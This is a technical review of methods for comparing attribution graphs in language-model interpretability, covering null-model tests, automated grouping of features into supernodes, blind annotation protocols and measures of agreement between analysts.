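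Shuffling group membership is a useful test of arrows because large groups are very likely to have arrows between them. Suppose a source group has four features, a target group has three, and each of the 12 feature pairs independently has a 10% chance of an edge. The chance of at least one edge is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. With ten features in each group, it is over 99.9%. If the analyst draws an arrow whenever there is at least one edge, nearly all large groups will have arrows between them in both graphs. A stricter version of the test shuffles features only within their own layers, so that each group stays in the same layers.

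To rewire a graph, a program picks two edges, a → b and c → d, where a and c are in one layer and b and d are in another. It replaces them with a → d and c → b, and repeats this swap with other pairs many times. Every feature keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges, and all edges still run forwards. Because the features stay the same, this null model can't test feature overlap. It can show whether two graphs share more edges, or more patterns such as feedforward loops, than expected from their shared features and layers.

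Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the effect of removing what a model has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered versions of each:

| Version | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised | The architecture, and the mean and variance of each weight matrix | All other learned structure |
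| Randomised except embeddings | The same, plus the trained input and output vectors for tokens | What the layers in between learned |
| Untrained | The architecture and the original starting weights | All training |
| Noise input | All the trained weights | A consistent input vector for each token |

Heap and colleagues had a language model describe 100 sampled features from each autoencoder, then scored how well the descriptions identified the tokens that activate those features. In many settings, descriptions of features from the randomised and untrained models scored about as well as those from the trained model. Only the noise-input version scored near chance. Features can therefore have accurate, readable labels even when the model is untrained.

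In the trained models, however, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while in the randomised models they still responded mostly to one token or a few. An attribution graph from a random model would therefore probably have readable "Dallas" and "capital" features, but a "Texas" feature that is active on "Dallas" would be surprising. Matching labels near the input are weaker evidence of a learned mechanism than matching labels for intermediate concepts.

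Running this test on attribution graphs would take a lot of compute, because each random model would need its own transcoder. Researchers would also have to choose which output to trace back from, since a random model is unlikely to output "Austin".

Most published tests of circuit similarity use a simpler null in which every set of components of a given size is equally likely. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) uses it to compare circuits in base models with those in their instruction-tuned versions. For random sets of ten attention heads, 95% of overlaps were at or below about 0.05. The observed overlaps were far higher, with p-values of at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

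Such a test can be too lenient if the important heads are concentrated in a few layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares sycophancy with lying, therefore adds a stricter test that shuffles heads only within their own layers. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, which has 208 heads, the two circuits had 15 heads each and shared 13. Two random sets of that size would share about one. The overlap remained significant (p < 0.0001) in all eight models given the stricter test.

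These tests show that the shared heads are very unlikely to be a coincidence, but not that they are specific to those two tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components in the circuits for all six of their tasks. Three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the start-of-text marker. General-purpose components like these could easily let two unrelated tasks pass a random-set test, so unrelated prompts are a stricter control than random sets.

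Permutation tests can also detect small differences between circuits that look alike. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares how importance is distributed over token positions in five input conditions. The distributions were similar, with 64% to 74% of importance at the final position in every model. But a permutation test that shuffled the condition labels still detected differences, with p-values of 0.0011 for the smallest model and 0.0001 for the other four. Two circuits can be more alike than chance and still differ reliably, so the size of the overlap matters as well as its p-value.

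No one seems to have published a null-model test of the similarity between supernode graphs. Birardi and Paulo run permutation tests on individual features, and use random feature sets and shuffled labels only as controls for steering. Palit and colleagues run permutations on attribution graphs, but they test whether a graph's structure predicts a probe's accuracy. Li and Subramani's feature circuits have no supernodes. Shuffling group membership would be the easiest test to add, since it needs only the saved graphs and the analyst's groups.

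## Automated grouping and what it controls for

If a program forms the supernodes, an analyst can't adjust them to make two graphs match. In 2025 no program grouped features well enough to replace manual grouping. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors, which record what each feature adds to the residual stream, and by the graph's adjacency matrix, the table of its edges. Neither method could produce every grouping they needed to explain the mechanisms they had found.

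The manual groups rest on several kinds of similarity. The "Digital" features share edges to later nodes, while the "Michael Jordan" features share a subject but may have quite different edges. A program that uses a single measure of similarity could easily recover one of these groups and miss the other.

However, Ameisen and colleagues were asking whether clustering could illustrate their claims about particular prompts. To compare two prompts, it helps if the grouping method doesn't depend on the claim. Several later methods can group whole graphs automatically, but each still requires a person to make choices, some of which affect how alike two graphs look.

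### Grouping by causes and effects

*ADAG* groups MLP neurons by what activates them and how they change the output, though the procedure would also work on transcoder features. It has five steps:

1. Trace a graph for every prompt in a dataset, and keep the neurons that contribute more than 0.5% of the combined score of the five likeliest next tokens.
2. Give each neuron two profiles on each prompt. The input profile lists how much of its activation comes from each token of the prompt, and the output profile lists how much it raises or lowers each candidate next token.
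3. For every pair of neurons, compare the input profiles and the output profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 for profiles with the same proportions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.
4. Combine the two similarities and average the result over all prompts on which both neurons appear.
5. Divide the neurons into clusters, using the averages as measures of how closely they belong together.

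The combination in step 4 is a harmonic mean. If I is the input similarity and O the output similarity, with negative values replaced by 0, then

`similarity(i, j) = average over shared prompts of [ 2 × I × O / (I + O) ]`

A harmonic mean is high only if both values are high. With I = 0.9 and O = 0.1, it is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions, O is 0 and so is their similarity. This avoids mixing opposite effects, which can happen when an analyst groups by inputs alone.

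Step 5 uses spectral clustering. This treats the neurons as a network whose links have the strengths from step 4, and looks for sets of neurons with strong links inside the set and weak links to the rest. *ADAG* compares several versions on a dataset of questions about state capitals, with 16 and with 64 clusters:

| Method | Silhouette score (16 / 64) | Variation in cluster size (16 / 64) | Pairs with opposite effects (16 / 64) |
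|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised spectral clustering | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised spectral clustering | −0.10 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.40 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Ordinary mean, unnormalised spectral clustering | 0.09 / 0.27 | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
| K-means on the joined profiles | −0.06 / 0.02 | 2.97 / 4.16 | 14.4% / 10.3% |

Both versions with an ordinary mean set negative averages to 0. The variation in size is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean, so a high value means a few clusters are much larger than the rest. The silhouette score compares each neuron's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other cluster. It is close to 1 when clusters are well separated and near 0 when neurons lie near a border between clusters.

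*ADAG* uses the harmonic version because it produces clusters of similar size and almost never mixes opposite effects. But silhouette scores of 0.07 and 0.19 are low. Many neurons are almost as close to another cluster as to their own, so the borders between groups are partly arbitrary, even though they come from an algorithm. The score also relies on the same profiles as the clustering, so it can't show whether those profiles are the right basis for grouping neurons.

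A person still chooses the number of clusters. *ADAG* uses 64 for the capital questions and 20 for a set of prompts that can lead the model to give dangerous medical advice. Fewer clusters make a match between graphs more likely. If there were only one cluster, every graph would contain it and every pair would match perfectly. An analyst should therefore repeat a comparison with several numbers of clusters, just as they would with several pruning thresholds.

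The most useful property for comparing prompts is that the method makes one set of clusters for the whole dataset. A neuron can't belong to "Texas" on one prompt and "nearby states" on another. A program can also match clusters across graphs by number, without reading any labels. The appendix lists the clusters for three questions, whose answers are Austin, Sacramento and Atlanta, and these lists are enough to calculate the overlap:

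| Answers | Clusters in each graph | Shared clusters | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin and Sacramento | 25 and 22 | 17 | 0.57 |
| Austin and Atlanta | 25 and 20 | 15 | 0.50 |
| Sacramento and Atlanta | 22 and 20 | 13 | 0.45 |

About half of the clusters recur, but some of these have little effect on the answers. For example, the Austin and Sacramento graphs share clusters labelled "Iowa Cedar Rapids", "Hawaii Hilo" and "Las Vegas Nevada", and switching any of these off hardly changes either answer. The published Dallas diagram shows only the 50 strongest edges between clusters and omits clusters left without an edge, so comparing such diagrams would give a different overlap from comparing the complete lists of clusters.

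The overlap also leaves out the correspondence that makes the Dallas and California questions interesting, because the method doesn't pair the "Dallas Texas" cluster in the Austin graph with the "Los Angeles California" cluster in the Sacramento graph. The formula gives two neurons a similarity of 0 if they never appear on the same prompt, which will often be true of neurons specific to different states. An analyst still needs labels or interventions to claim that these clusters play the same role.

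### Grouping by responses to test sentences

Birardi and Paulo group features by fixed rules. For each prompt, a language model lists the main concepts and writes four or five short sentences, called probe prompts, about them. For the Dallas prompt, these include "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas" and "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A program then measures how strongly each feature in the graph responds to each token of the probe prompts.

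The probes can reveal a role that isn't clear from one prompt. One feature in the Dallas graph is active only on the final "is", with a value of 3.6, so it could easily be mistaken for a feature that detects the word "is". On the probes, it is active on "is", "the" and "as" when "capital" comes next, reaching 62.9 on one of them. The program therefore names it "Say (capital)".

The rules apply in a strict order, and the first one that fits determines the feature's role:

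| Order | Condition | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Peaks on the same single token in at least 80% of probes | Detector for one word |
| 2 | Peaks much more strongly on function words than on content words, with a confidence of at least 0.90, and is in layer 7 or later | "Say X" |
| 3 | Has a sparsity below 0.45, meaning that its activity is spread over the sentence | Relationship |
| 4 | Is in layer 3 or earlier, or peaks mainly on content words | Broader concept |
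| 5 | Fits none of the above | Excluded |

"Much more strongly" in rule 2 means by at least half of the feature's maximum activation. Rule 4 also accepts features that fall short of this margin. The program then names each feature after a token, merges features that have the same role and name, and drops features whose role or name varies too much across the probes.

On the Dallas prompt, the automated grouping produces eight supernodes, named "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". They contain 458 features, or about 57 each, compared with about four per supernode in the human annotation. This difference in size partly explains why the automated supernodes cover more of the graph.

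Fixed rules treat every graph alike, but they can still create false differences. Suppose the model has two near-identical features that peak on "is" before a capital city, one in layer 6 and one in layer 7. If their activity isn't spread out enough to fit rule 3, the layer-7 feature will join a "Say X" group and the layer-6 feature will be left out. Two prompts that activate different members of this pair would then seem to differ in an important step.

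The effect of the exact cut-offs on the results is only partly known. Birardi and Paulo refined the cut-offs by hand on a few pilot graphs, and they list as a limitation that they didn't measure threshold sensitivity. However, an appendix reports a small test in which moving each of the four main cut-offs by 10% changed the role of between 0.05% and 1.5% of features. This is reassuring about small changes to one cut-off at a time, but the test doesn't cover larger changes or changes to several cut-offs at once, and it doesn't measure the effect on similarity between graphs.

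The four roles also simplify what the features do. When Birardi and Paulo ran standard clustering algorithms on about 8,000 features, using the same measurements, the algorithms selected between 8 and 13 clusters. The one-word detectors, for example, split into two distinct groups. The four roles therefore combine features that finer categories would separate, which makes it easier for two graphs to match.

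The rules also fit some kinds of prompt better than others. Birardi and Paulo compared the rules' groupings with an automatic division into four clusters, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The index was 0.60 for prompts about products, 0.50 for books, 0.35 for US capitals and 0.24 for paintings. A comparison across these domains could therefore reflect how well the rules suit each one. Language matters even more. When Birardi and Paulo ran the English rules on a French prompt, the results were incoherent until they added French function words to the program's list.

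### Grouping by written descriptions

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. A language model, GPT-5 mini, first writes a short description of each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The same model then groups the descriptions in three phases:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups and places features in them.
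2. It reads the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each to an existing group, to a new group (which the instructions say should be rare) or to no group.
3. It reviews the result, drops groups that seem irrelevant, merges equivalent ones and moves features that are in the wrong place.

Patel and colleagues compared these groups with human ones on 15 graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated by hand. In the feature detection test, a language model reads a description of a group and picks which one of ten feature descriptions belongs to it. In the text detection test, the model reads ten short texts and picks the five that activate the group's features.

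| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Automated, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Automated, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | Not given |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | |

The automated groups clearly do better on feature detection, but the test favors them because GPT-5 mini formed its groups by reading feature descriptions, and the test measures whether a group's members have similar descriptions. A human annotator can also consider a feature's position and edges in the graph, which may lead to good groups whose descriptions are less alike. On the text detection test, which uses the activating texts themselves, the human groups and the automated groups of similar size score almost the same.

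The wrong options, which come from ungrouped features in the same graph, may also explain part of the 93.4%. If a human annotator grouped five "Texas" features and left out ten others, some of those ten could appear as wrong options that fit the description just as well. When GPT-5 mini has gone through the entire graph, most of the relevant features are already in groups, so the ungrouped ones are easier to rule out.

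Even a high score doesn't mean that the groups show how the model works. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on about 200 addition prompts, for which earlier work had found separate pathways for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. A language model judged that only 12 of the resulting 1,885 groups were named after a step in the arithmetic. Most had names such as "plus sign" or "digit tokens". Yet the feature detection score was 87% on the graphs for 20 of these prompts.

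This matters for comparisons between prompts. Two models could add numbers by quite different methods and still produce graphs with coherent groups for digits, a plus sign and the next number. The diagrams would match because the groups describe material that any addition prompt contains.

The pipeline did better at finding the intermediate step in the 100 questions about capitals. It produced a group for the right state or country in 97 of the 99 graphs where features for it survived pruning. But all the questions have two steps, so the result doesn't show how often the pipeline would report a step that the model skipped.

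### Comparing the measures of similarity

No published study seems to have run these three methods on the same graphs. Patel and colleagues used *ADAG*'s code to build neuron graphs for their 100 capital prompts, so someone would only need to run *ADAG*'s clustering on those graphs and compare the groups.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison and introduces a fourth method. It represents each feature by the set of contexts in which the feature is most active, weighted by activation strength. The distance between two features is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total work needed to turn one weighted set into the other. Moving weight between two contexts takes more work if the model represents them very differently. A standard clustering algorithm then groups features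 that are close together, with the number of groups fixed in advance by a person.

They tested the method on feature circuits built from sparse autoencoders. For each group, a language model described half of the members, then tried to recognise a member from the other half among features from different groups. With 50 features and five groups, the average accuracy over 200 circuits was:

| Basis for grouping | Gemma-2-2B | GPT-2 small |
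|---|---|---|
| Activation contexts | 0.605 | 0.688 |
| Decoder vectors, by angle | 0.519 | 0.690 |
| Decoder vectors, by distance | 0.549 | 0.557 |
| Grouping by a language model | 0.582 | 0.654 |

These results help explain why Ameisen and colleagues got disappointing results from clustering on decoder vectors. Dictionaries for different layers are trained to reconstruct different activations, so a direction in one layer may not mean the same thing in another. On Gemma-2-2B, both methods that use decoder vectors do worse than the other two. On GPT-2 small, however, comparing decoder vectors by angle works as well as any other method.

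The advantage over grouping by a language model is small, and on Gemma-2-2B the 90% confidence intervals (about ±0.014) overlap slightly. The language model in this test was also not GPT-5 mini, and it did not follow Patel and colleagues' three phases. As in their tests, a good score means that a language model can recognise the groups, but the groups may not correspond to steps in the computation.

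Activation contexts may still preserve distinctions that written descriptions lose. Cao and colleagues asked volunteers to rank the matches that different methods proposed for each of 100 features involved in adding single digits. The volunteers could see which sums activated each feature but not which method had proposed each match. They ranked the matches based on activation contexts well above the others. The test covered matching pairs of features, so we don't yet know whether the method would also group addition features usefully.

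### Why automated grouping is not blind

Grouping is automated when a program does it by a stated procedure. It is blind when the person or program forming the groups has no access to information that could favour a particular result, such as the prompt, the model's answer or the hypothesis. Automated grouping is therefore not blind if the program is given such information, and a person can group features blind if it is withheld.

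Patel and colleagues' pipeline is automated, but in every phase GPT-5 mini receives the original prompt and the studied model's three most likely next tokens. For the Dallas prompt, it can therefore infer that Texas should be the intermediate step before reading any feature descriptions.

The instructions also set the goal of a "cohesive attribution graph that highlights the main intent and meaning of the prompt", in which each group should feel connected to at least one other. In the last phase, GPT-5 mini must drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning, but keep those that represent an intermediate step. The examples in the instructions are also close to the capitals test. They give "say California" as a better label than "say a place" and include neighbouring states among the groups worth keeping.

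All of this is sensible if the aim is a readable diagram. Patel and colleagues present their pipeline as a way to generate hypotheses. As safeguards, they require group names to come from the feature descriptions, not the prompt, and tell the model that leaving a feature ungrouped is not a failure. GPT-5 mini therefore shouldn't create a "Texas" group without any Texas features. But it can still give a few weak Texas features their own group without doing the same for equally strong features on another subject.

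The instructions also leave grammatical features for prepositions, punctuation and sentence structure ungrouped unless they are central to the prompt, and the final phase dissolves any such groups that remain. This can hide a similarity or a difference between two prompts, as can happen when analysts leave out "boring" features by hand.

Control pairs can't fully correct for an annotator that knows the prompt. They reveal bias that affects every pair of graphs equally, but an annotator that expects a two-step answer will favour the same kind of diagram for Dallas and Oakland, and a different one for an unrelated prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this raises the similarity of the Dallas and Oakland graphs by 0.30 and that of the average control pair by 0.05. Subtracting the control similarity would then leave 0.25 that seems to come from the model but came from the annotator's expectations.

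Other two-step questions that invite the same expectations would be better controls. Researchers could also measure the effect directly by grouping every graph twice, once with the prompt and predicted tokens and once without them. In a third run, they could give GPT-5 mini the features of the Dallas graph with the Oakland prompt. If the "Texas" group shrank or disappeared, that would show that the prompt influences which features count as important.

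The other methods leave less room for such expectations but do not exclude them. The rules of Birardi and Paulo ignore what the prompt means, but the language model that writes the probes works from a list of concepts that the researchers expect to find. The probes can therefore include "Texas" although the Dallas prompt never mentions it. A feature that responds to many Texan place names might be active on "Dallas" in the original prompt, peak on "Texas" in the probes and so be named "Texas". The resulting group would look like an intermediate step even if the feature had only helped the model recognise the city.

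The clustering in *ADAG* and in the work of Cao and colleagues uses only numbers, so a person's expectations about the answer don't enter the clustering itself. They could still affect the result if the person tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one that gives the clearest diagram. Fixing that number before looking at any diagrams would prevent this.

### What each method keeps constant

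Manual groupings can vary because two analysts make different decisions, or because one analyst treats two prompts differently. Automation mostly removes the variation between analysts, but the methods differ in how far they remove variation between prompts:

| Method | Would two analysts get the same groups? | Does a feature keep its group on every prompt? | What a person still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
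| *ADAG* | Yes, with the same prompts and settings | Yes | Prompts in the dataset, number of clusters, cut-off for neurons |
| Birardi and Paulo | Yes, with the same probes | No | Expected concepts, cut-offs, list of function words |
| Patel and colleagues | Probably similar ones | No | Instructions, annotating model, number of features |
| Cao and colleagues | Yes, with the same texts and settings | No | Texts, number of groups |

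It is less clear whether Patel and colleagues' method would produce the same groups again, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. They repeated each scoring question with five random seeds, which measures how stable the scores are for a given set of groups. Measuring how stable the groups are would require running the whole grouping again and comparing the results.

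Automated grouping removes the variation between analysts, so researchers can change one part of the analysis at a time. Patel and colleagues applied the same pipeline to MLP neurons and to transcoder features on their capital prompts. It placed 60.2% of the transcoder features in groups but only 21.6% of the neurons. For the question about Burlington, the transcoder graph has a "Vermont" group and the neuron graph does not. With manual groups, researchers could not have told whether such a difference came from the units or from how the annotator happened to group them.

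Keeping a feature in the same group on every prompt is harder. The 29 features that changed groups between Birardi and Paulo's Dallas and Oakland graphs did so under identical rules, mostly because the group names follow the content of the probes. Cao and colleagues offer a partial solution. They cluster many circuits for similar tasks separately, count how often each pair of features shares a group, and form new groups from the pairs that do so most often. The new groups therefore don't depend on how the algorithm divided any single graph. In circuits for continuing number sequences, this method produced one group for opening brackets and another for features that recognise a repeated pattern.

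All four methods share a bias in that none of them uses the direct edges between features to group them. In both the chain (a to b to c) and the fork (a to b and a to c), features b and c depend on the same words in the prompt and promote the same output, so *ADAG* gives them the highest possible similarity. If b and c also respond to similar text, the other three methods would probably group them too. Patel and colleagues say that their pipeline ignores each feature's layer, its position, and the attribution flowing between features.

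All these methods could therefore produce the same diagram for both, as a human analyst might. Control pairs would show how often this makes unrelated prompts match, but they couldn't recover the missing order of the steps.

### Testing on prompts that skip the step

The 97 groups found on 100 capital prompts would be much stronger evidence with a matching test on prompts of the same form that the model answers without the intermediate step. Suppose a pipeline reported a state or country on 5 of 100 such prompts. It would then be about 19 times as likely to report one when the model uses the intermediate step as when it doesn't. If it reported one on 60 of them, the ratio would be only 1.6, and finding the group would be very weak evidence that the model uses the step.

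It is hard to know whether the model skips the step. Researchers could train a copy of the model to complete "The capital of the state containing Velmore is" with an invented name, without training it on which state Velmore is in. The copy would have no state to recall, so a group for a particular state would be a false alarm. They would also need to check that the transcoder still fits the copy, because larger error terms could hide part of the computation.

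Testing a language model as annotator only on invented cities would make it look more reliable than it is. GPT-5 mini associates Dallas with Texas but has no such association for the invented Velmore, so prior expectations could not influence its grouping. The test therefore also needs real cities. One simple version would remove every feature whose description mentions Texas from the existing Dallas graph, while leaving the prompt and the predicted answer in place. If GPT-5 mini still produced a "Texas" group from what was left, it would be relying on its own knowledge of geography.

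Natural examples would be the most convincing, since a model may well have memorised some capitals directly. Researchers could find them by suppressing the state features in the real model and looking for prompts on which the answer hardly changes. That search could miss state features that the dictionary failed to learn, so it would work best alongside the invented cities. The same prompts could be used with all four methods to show whether a group for the intermediate step appears because the model used that step or because the question suggests it.

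## Blind grouping and agreement between analysts

No published study appears to have tried blind grouping on attribution graphs or measured how closely two people agree when they group the same graph. The nearest evidence is the feature detection test by Patel and colleagues, in which the human groups scored 67%, 66% and 58% with three different language models as judges. These scores can't show how much annotators agree, because each graph had only one human grouping; they only compare the judges.

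Other fields neglect blinding too. Melissa Kardish and colleagues surveyed 492 studies in ecology, evolution and behaviour, and Nautilus reported that only a little over 13% of the experiments open to observer bias mentioned any blinding.

### What can steer a grouping

An analyst who groups the Dallas graph usually knows all of the following:

| Information | How it could steer the grouping | Can someone hide it? |
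|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis | The analyst looks for the expected steps | Yes |
| The finished diagram of the other graph | The analyst recreates its boxes | Yes |
| Existing labels | The analyst groups by name without checking the evidence | Yes |
| The prompt | The analyst expects a state between the city and the capital | Partly |
| The model's output | The analyst expects a "say Austin" group | Partly |
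| The features' example texts | They reveal what each feature is about | No |

Annotators still need the example texts to group features, but these texts also reveal much of the prompt and the output. Someone who sees features that respond to "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital", and then one that promotes "Austin", will soon guess the question.

Researchers can make that guess less useful by adding decoys, such as the graph for "The football team from Dallas is called the". An annotator may realise that several prompts mention Dallas, but won't know which graphs the researchers expect to contain a state. If annotators form a "Texas" group for the football prompt too, the group may appear whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, whether or not the model needs the state to answer.

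After the annotators finish grouping, the researchers can ask each one to guess the prompts and the hypothesis. If most guess correctly, the blinding failed, and the researchers should report that.

### A workable protocol

A blind comparison of two graphs could have five steps:

1. **Settle the rules on pilot prompts.** The researchers choose the pruning threshold, the grounds for grouping features, the minimum group size and the level of description for labels. They write these down and don't use the pilot prompts again.
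2. **Prepare the graphs.** A coordinator who does no grouping removes the prompts, outputs and existing labels. The coordinator mixes the graphs of interest with graphs from control pairs and hands them out one at a time, in random order.
3. **Group every graph twice.** Two people work independently, and write labels only after fixing their groups.
4. **Match the groups without labels.** A third person decides which groups in two graphs correspond, using only their edges and measured effects.
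5. **Reveal and publish everything.** The coordinator discloses which graph was which, and the researchers publish every grouping, including any that disagree.

*Flexible Yet Fair*, an article on experimental psychology, describes a data manager whose job is like the coordinator's. The data manager blinds the data, and the analyst learns the outcome only after settling on a plan.

The amount of work is manageable. If two annotators each group two graphs of interest and 15 control graphs, they would produce 34 groupings. At one to two hours per grouping, this would take 34 to 68 hours in total.

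For the fourth step, the coordinator replaces each group's name with a number. The matcher sees the arrows between the numbered groups and how much the probability of the model's top answer changes when researchers switch each group off. The coordinator has to write "top answer" instead of "Austin" or "Sacramento", because the city names would reveal the labels.

Suppose each graph has five groups, and the researchers check the matcher's pairs against the pairs the labels suggest. A random choice among the 120 possible one-to-one pairings gets one pair right on average and has about a 9% chance of getting at least three right. But a matcher could beat chance just by pairing groups from similar layers, so a program that matches groups only by their average layer would be a better baseline.

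The matcher's evidence is also weaker if the annotators grouped features because their edges were similar, since similar arrows are then partly a product of the grouping. The coordinator could hide the edges until the groups are final and have the software draw the arrows afterwards. This would remove one of the grounds for grouping that Ameisen and colleagues use, so the pilot should test whether the annotators can form sensible groups without it.

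A stricter version would pool the features from all the graphs into one shuffled list and have annotators group them without knowing which graph each came from. Annotators could not then shape the Oakland groups to fit the Dallas ones, and a shared feature would belong to the same group in both graphs. But a feature's role can depend on the prompt, and this version would hide that.

### How closely two groupings agree

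Agreement between analysts is useful because there is no known correct grouping to check supernodes against. If two people independently reach similar groups, the groups are at least not one person's invention. They could still be wrong, especially if both people learned the method from the Dallas example and expect to find a supernode for a state.

The adjusted Rand index measures this agreement, corrected for chance. It is based on the ordinary Rand index, which is the share of all feature pairs on which two annotators agree. They agree on a pair if both put the two features in the same group or both put them in different groups.

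Suppose one annotator groups six features as {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6} and another groups them as {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}. The six features form 15 pairs:

| | Second annotator: together | Second annotator: apart |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: together | 2 | 1 |
| First annotator: apart | 4 | 8 |

The annotators agree on 2 + 8 = 10 pairs, so the Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67. Eight of those agreements are pairs of features that both annotators kept apart, which would often happen by chance and can make the index seem fairly high.

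To find the chance level, imagine shuffling the features at random while keeping the group sizes. The first annotator puts 3 pairs together, and each has a 6/15 chance of being together in the second grouping, which gives 1.2 pairs on average. The first annotator keeps 12 pairs apart, and each has a 9/15 chance of being apart in the second grouping, which gives 7.2. The expected agreement is therefore 8.4 pairs out of 15, or 0.56. The adjusted index divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

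`adjusted Rand index = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.667 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.24`

The two annotators in the example agree on two-thirds of the pairs, but their chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Negative values mean less agreement than expected by chance.

A further difficulty is that most features in attribution graphs belong to no group, and the treatment of these features can determine the result. In the graphs that Patel and colleagues used, human annotators grouped about 34 of roughly 585 features.

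Imagine a graph with 40 features. Both annotators leave out the same 30, and both sort the other 10 into two groups of five. But each of the first annotator's groups is split three to two between the second annotator's groups, which is about what chance would produce. The adjusted index could then take any of these values:

| Treatment of the 30 ungrouped features | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
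| Exclude them | −0.08 |
| Count each one as its own group | 0.38 |
| Count them all as one group | 0.94 |

The bottom row would look like excellent agreement, even though the two annotators agree only on which features to ignore. It is better to report the Jaccard overlap between the features each annotator selected (1.00 here) separately from the adjusted index for the features both selected (−0.08).

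Annotators may also agree on the groups but draw different arrows, for instance if they use different cut-offs. *EmpiriGraph-Psy* (2026) deals with a similar problem in graphs that human coders draw from psychology abstracts. Coders may name the same variable differently or describe it in more or less detail, so the method first aligns the nodes by their place in the graph. It then calculates kappa over every ordered pair of aligned nodes, so arrows drawn in opposite directions count as a disagreement.

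Matching analysts' supernodes by the features they share would be safer than matching them by graph structure. Structural matching favours whichever pairing makes the edges agree, so some of the measured agreement comes from the matching itself.

Agreement between annotators on a single graph also helps to interpret the similarity between two graphs. Suppose that two annotators' diagrams of the Dallas graph have a similarity of 0.60, while one annotator's diagrams of Dallas and Oakland have a similarity of 0.75. Changing the annotator then alters the diagram more than changing the prompt does, and some of the 0.75 probably reflects that annotator's habits. Comparing one annotator's Dallas diagram with another's Oakland diagram would keep the same person's habits from shaping both, as long as the researchers split the control pairs between annotators in the same way.

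### Evidence from other sciences

Physicists have used blinding to catch results that came from the analyst. Around 1980, William Fairbank's group levitated small niobium spheres in a magnetic field and reported electric charges one third that of an electron. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested repeating the work with unknown random numbers added to the measurements. According to *Blind Analyses*, a set of physics lecture slides, the fractional charges disappeared when the group finished the new analysis and subtracted the random numbers.

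The social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of blind analysis in an essay in *Nature*, Stanford News (2015) reported. Analysts can add noise to the data, shift all the values by a hidden amount or scramble the names of the experimental conditions. They then fix errors and choose methods before they know the results.

Scrambling the edges is a better way to blind supernode grouping than adding a random number, which doesn't work because nobody can add a number to a feature's meaning and subtract it later. A coordinator could give annotators a graph with rewired edges and restore the real ones after the groups are final. The annotators would see a realistic graph but couldn't adjust their groups to produce a particular diagram.

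Even with blinding, careful analysts can disagree widely because they make different reasonable choices. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) gave 70 teams the same brain scans and asked each team to test nine hypotheses, each about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity. The scans came from 108 people making risky decisions, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*. No two teams analysed the data in the same way.

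The share of teams that answered yes ranged from 5.7% to 84.3% across hypotheses. On the most divisive one, 37.1% said yes, so two teams picked at random would have agreed only about 53% of the time. *The Failure of Blobology*, a critical commentary, argues that the yes-or-no format contributed to the disagreement. The original study provides support for this, since teams reached different verdicts even when their intermediate statistical maps were highly correlated.

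The same could easily happen with attribution graphs. Two analysts might form nearly the same groups and still disagree on whether two prompts "share a motif", because one requires a stronger arrow. This is a good reason to publish the groupings and a graded similarity score along with the verdict.

Analysts' expectations may explain little of this kind of variation. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. They drew 89 conclusions, rejecting the hypothesis in 54, supporting it in 23 and judging in 12 that the data could not test it. Neither the researchers' competence nor their possible confirmation bias explained the spread. If the same is true of annotators of attribution graphs, blinding would remove one source of error but leave much of the disagreement.

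Analysts do sometimes largely agree, though. In *A many-analysts approach to the relation between religiosity and well-being*, 120 teams wrote an analysis plan before running it on data from 24 countries. All but three found that religious people report higher well-being. Another study tested agreement on fNIRS, a method of measuring brain activity with light. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, at least 80% of 38 teams agreed on five of seven hypotheses about groups of people.

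Teams in the light-based study tended to agree less on hypotheses with weaker support in earlier research. Well-supported effects may be easier to detect, but the teams may also have known what to expect. A study of how well analysts agree on attribution graphs should therefore include unfamiliar prompts, since two people who both draw a "Texas" box for the Dallas prompt may be remembering the published diagram.

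Researchers can use a multiverse analysis to study the variation that remains after blinding. It repeats an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. For example, a published analysis of data on 275 women's fertility, relationships and religiosity found a statistically significant interaction between fertility and relationship status. Only 7 of the 120 reasonable ways to process the same data gave a significant result. In a second dataset, with 502 women, 88 of 210 ways did.

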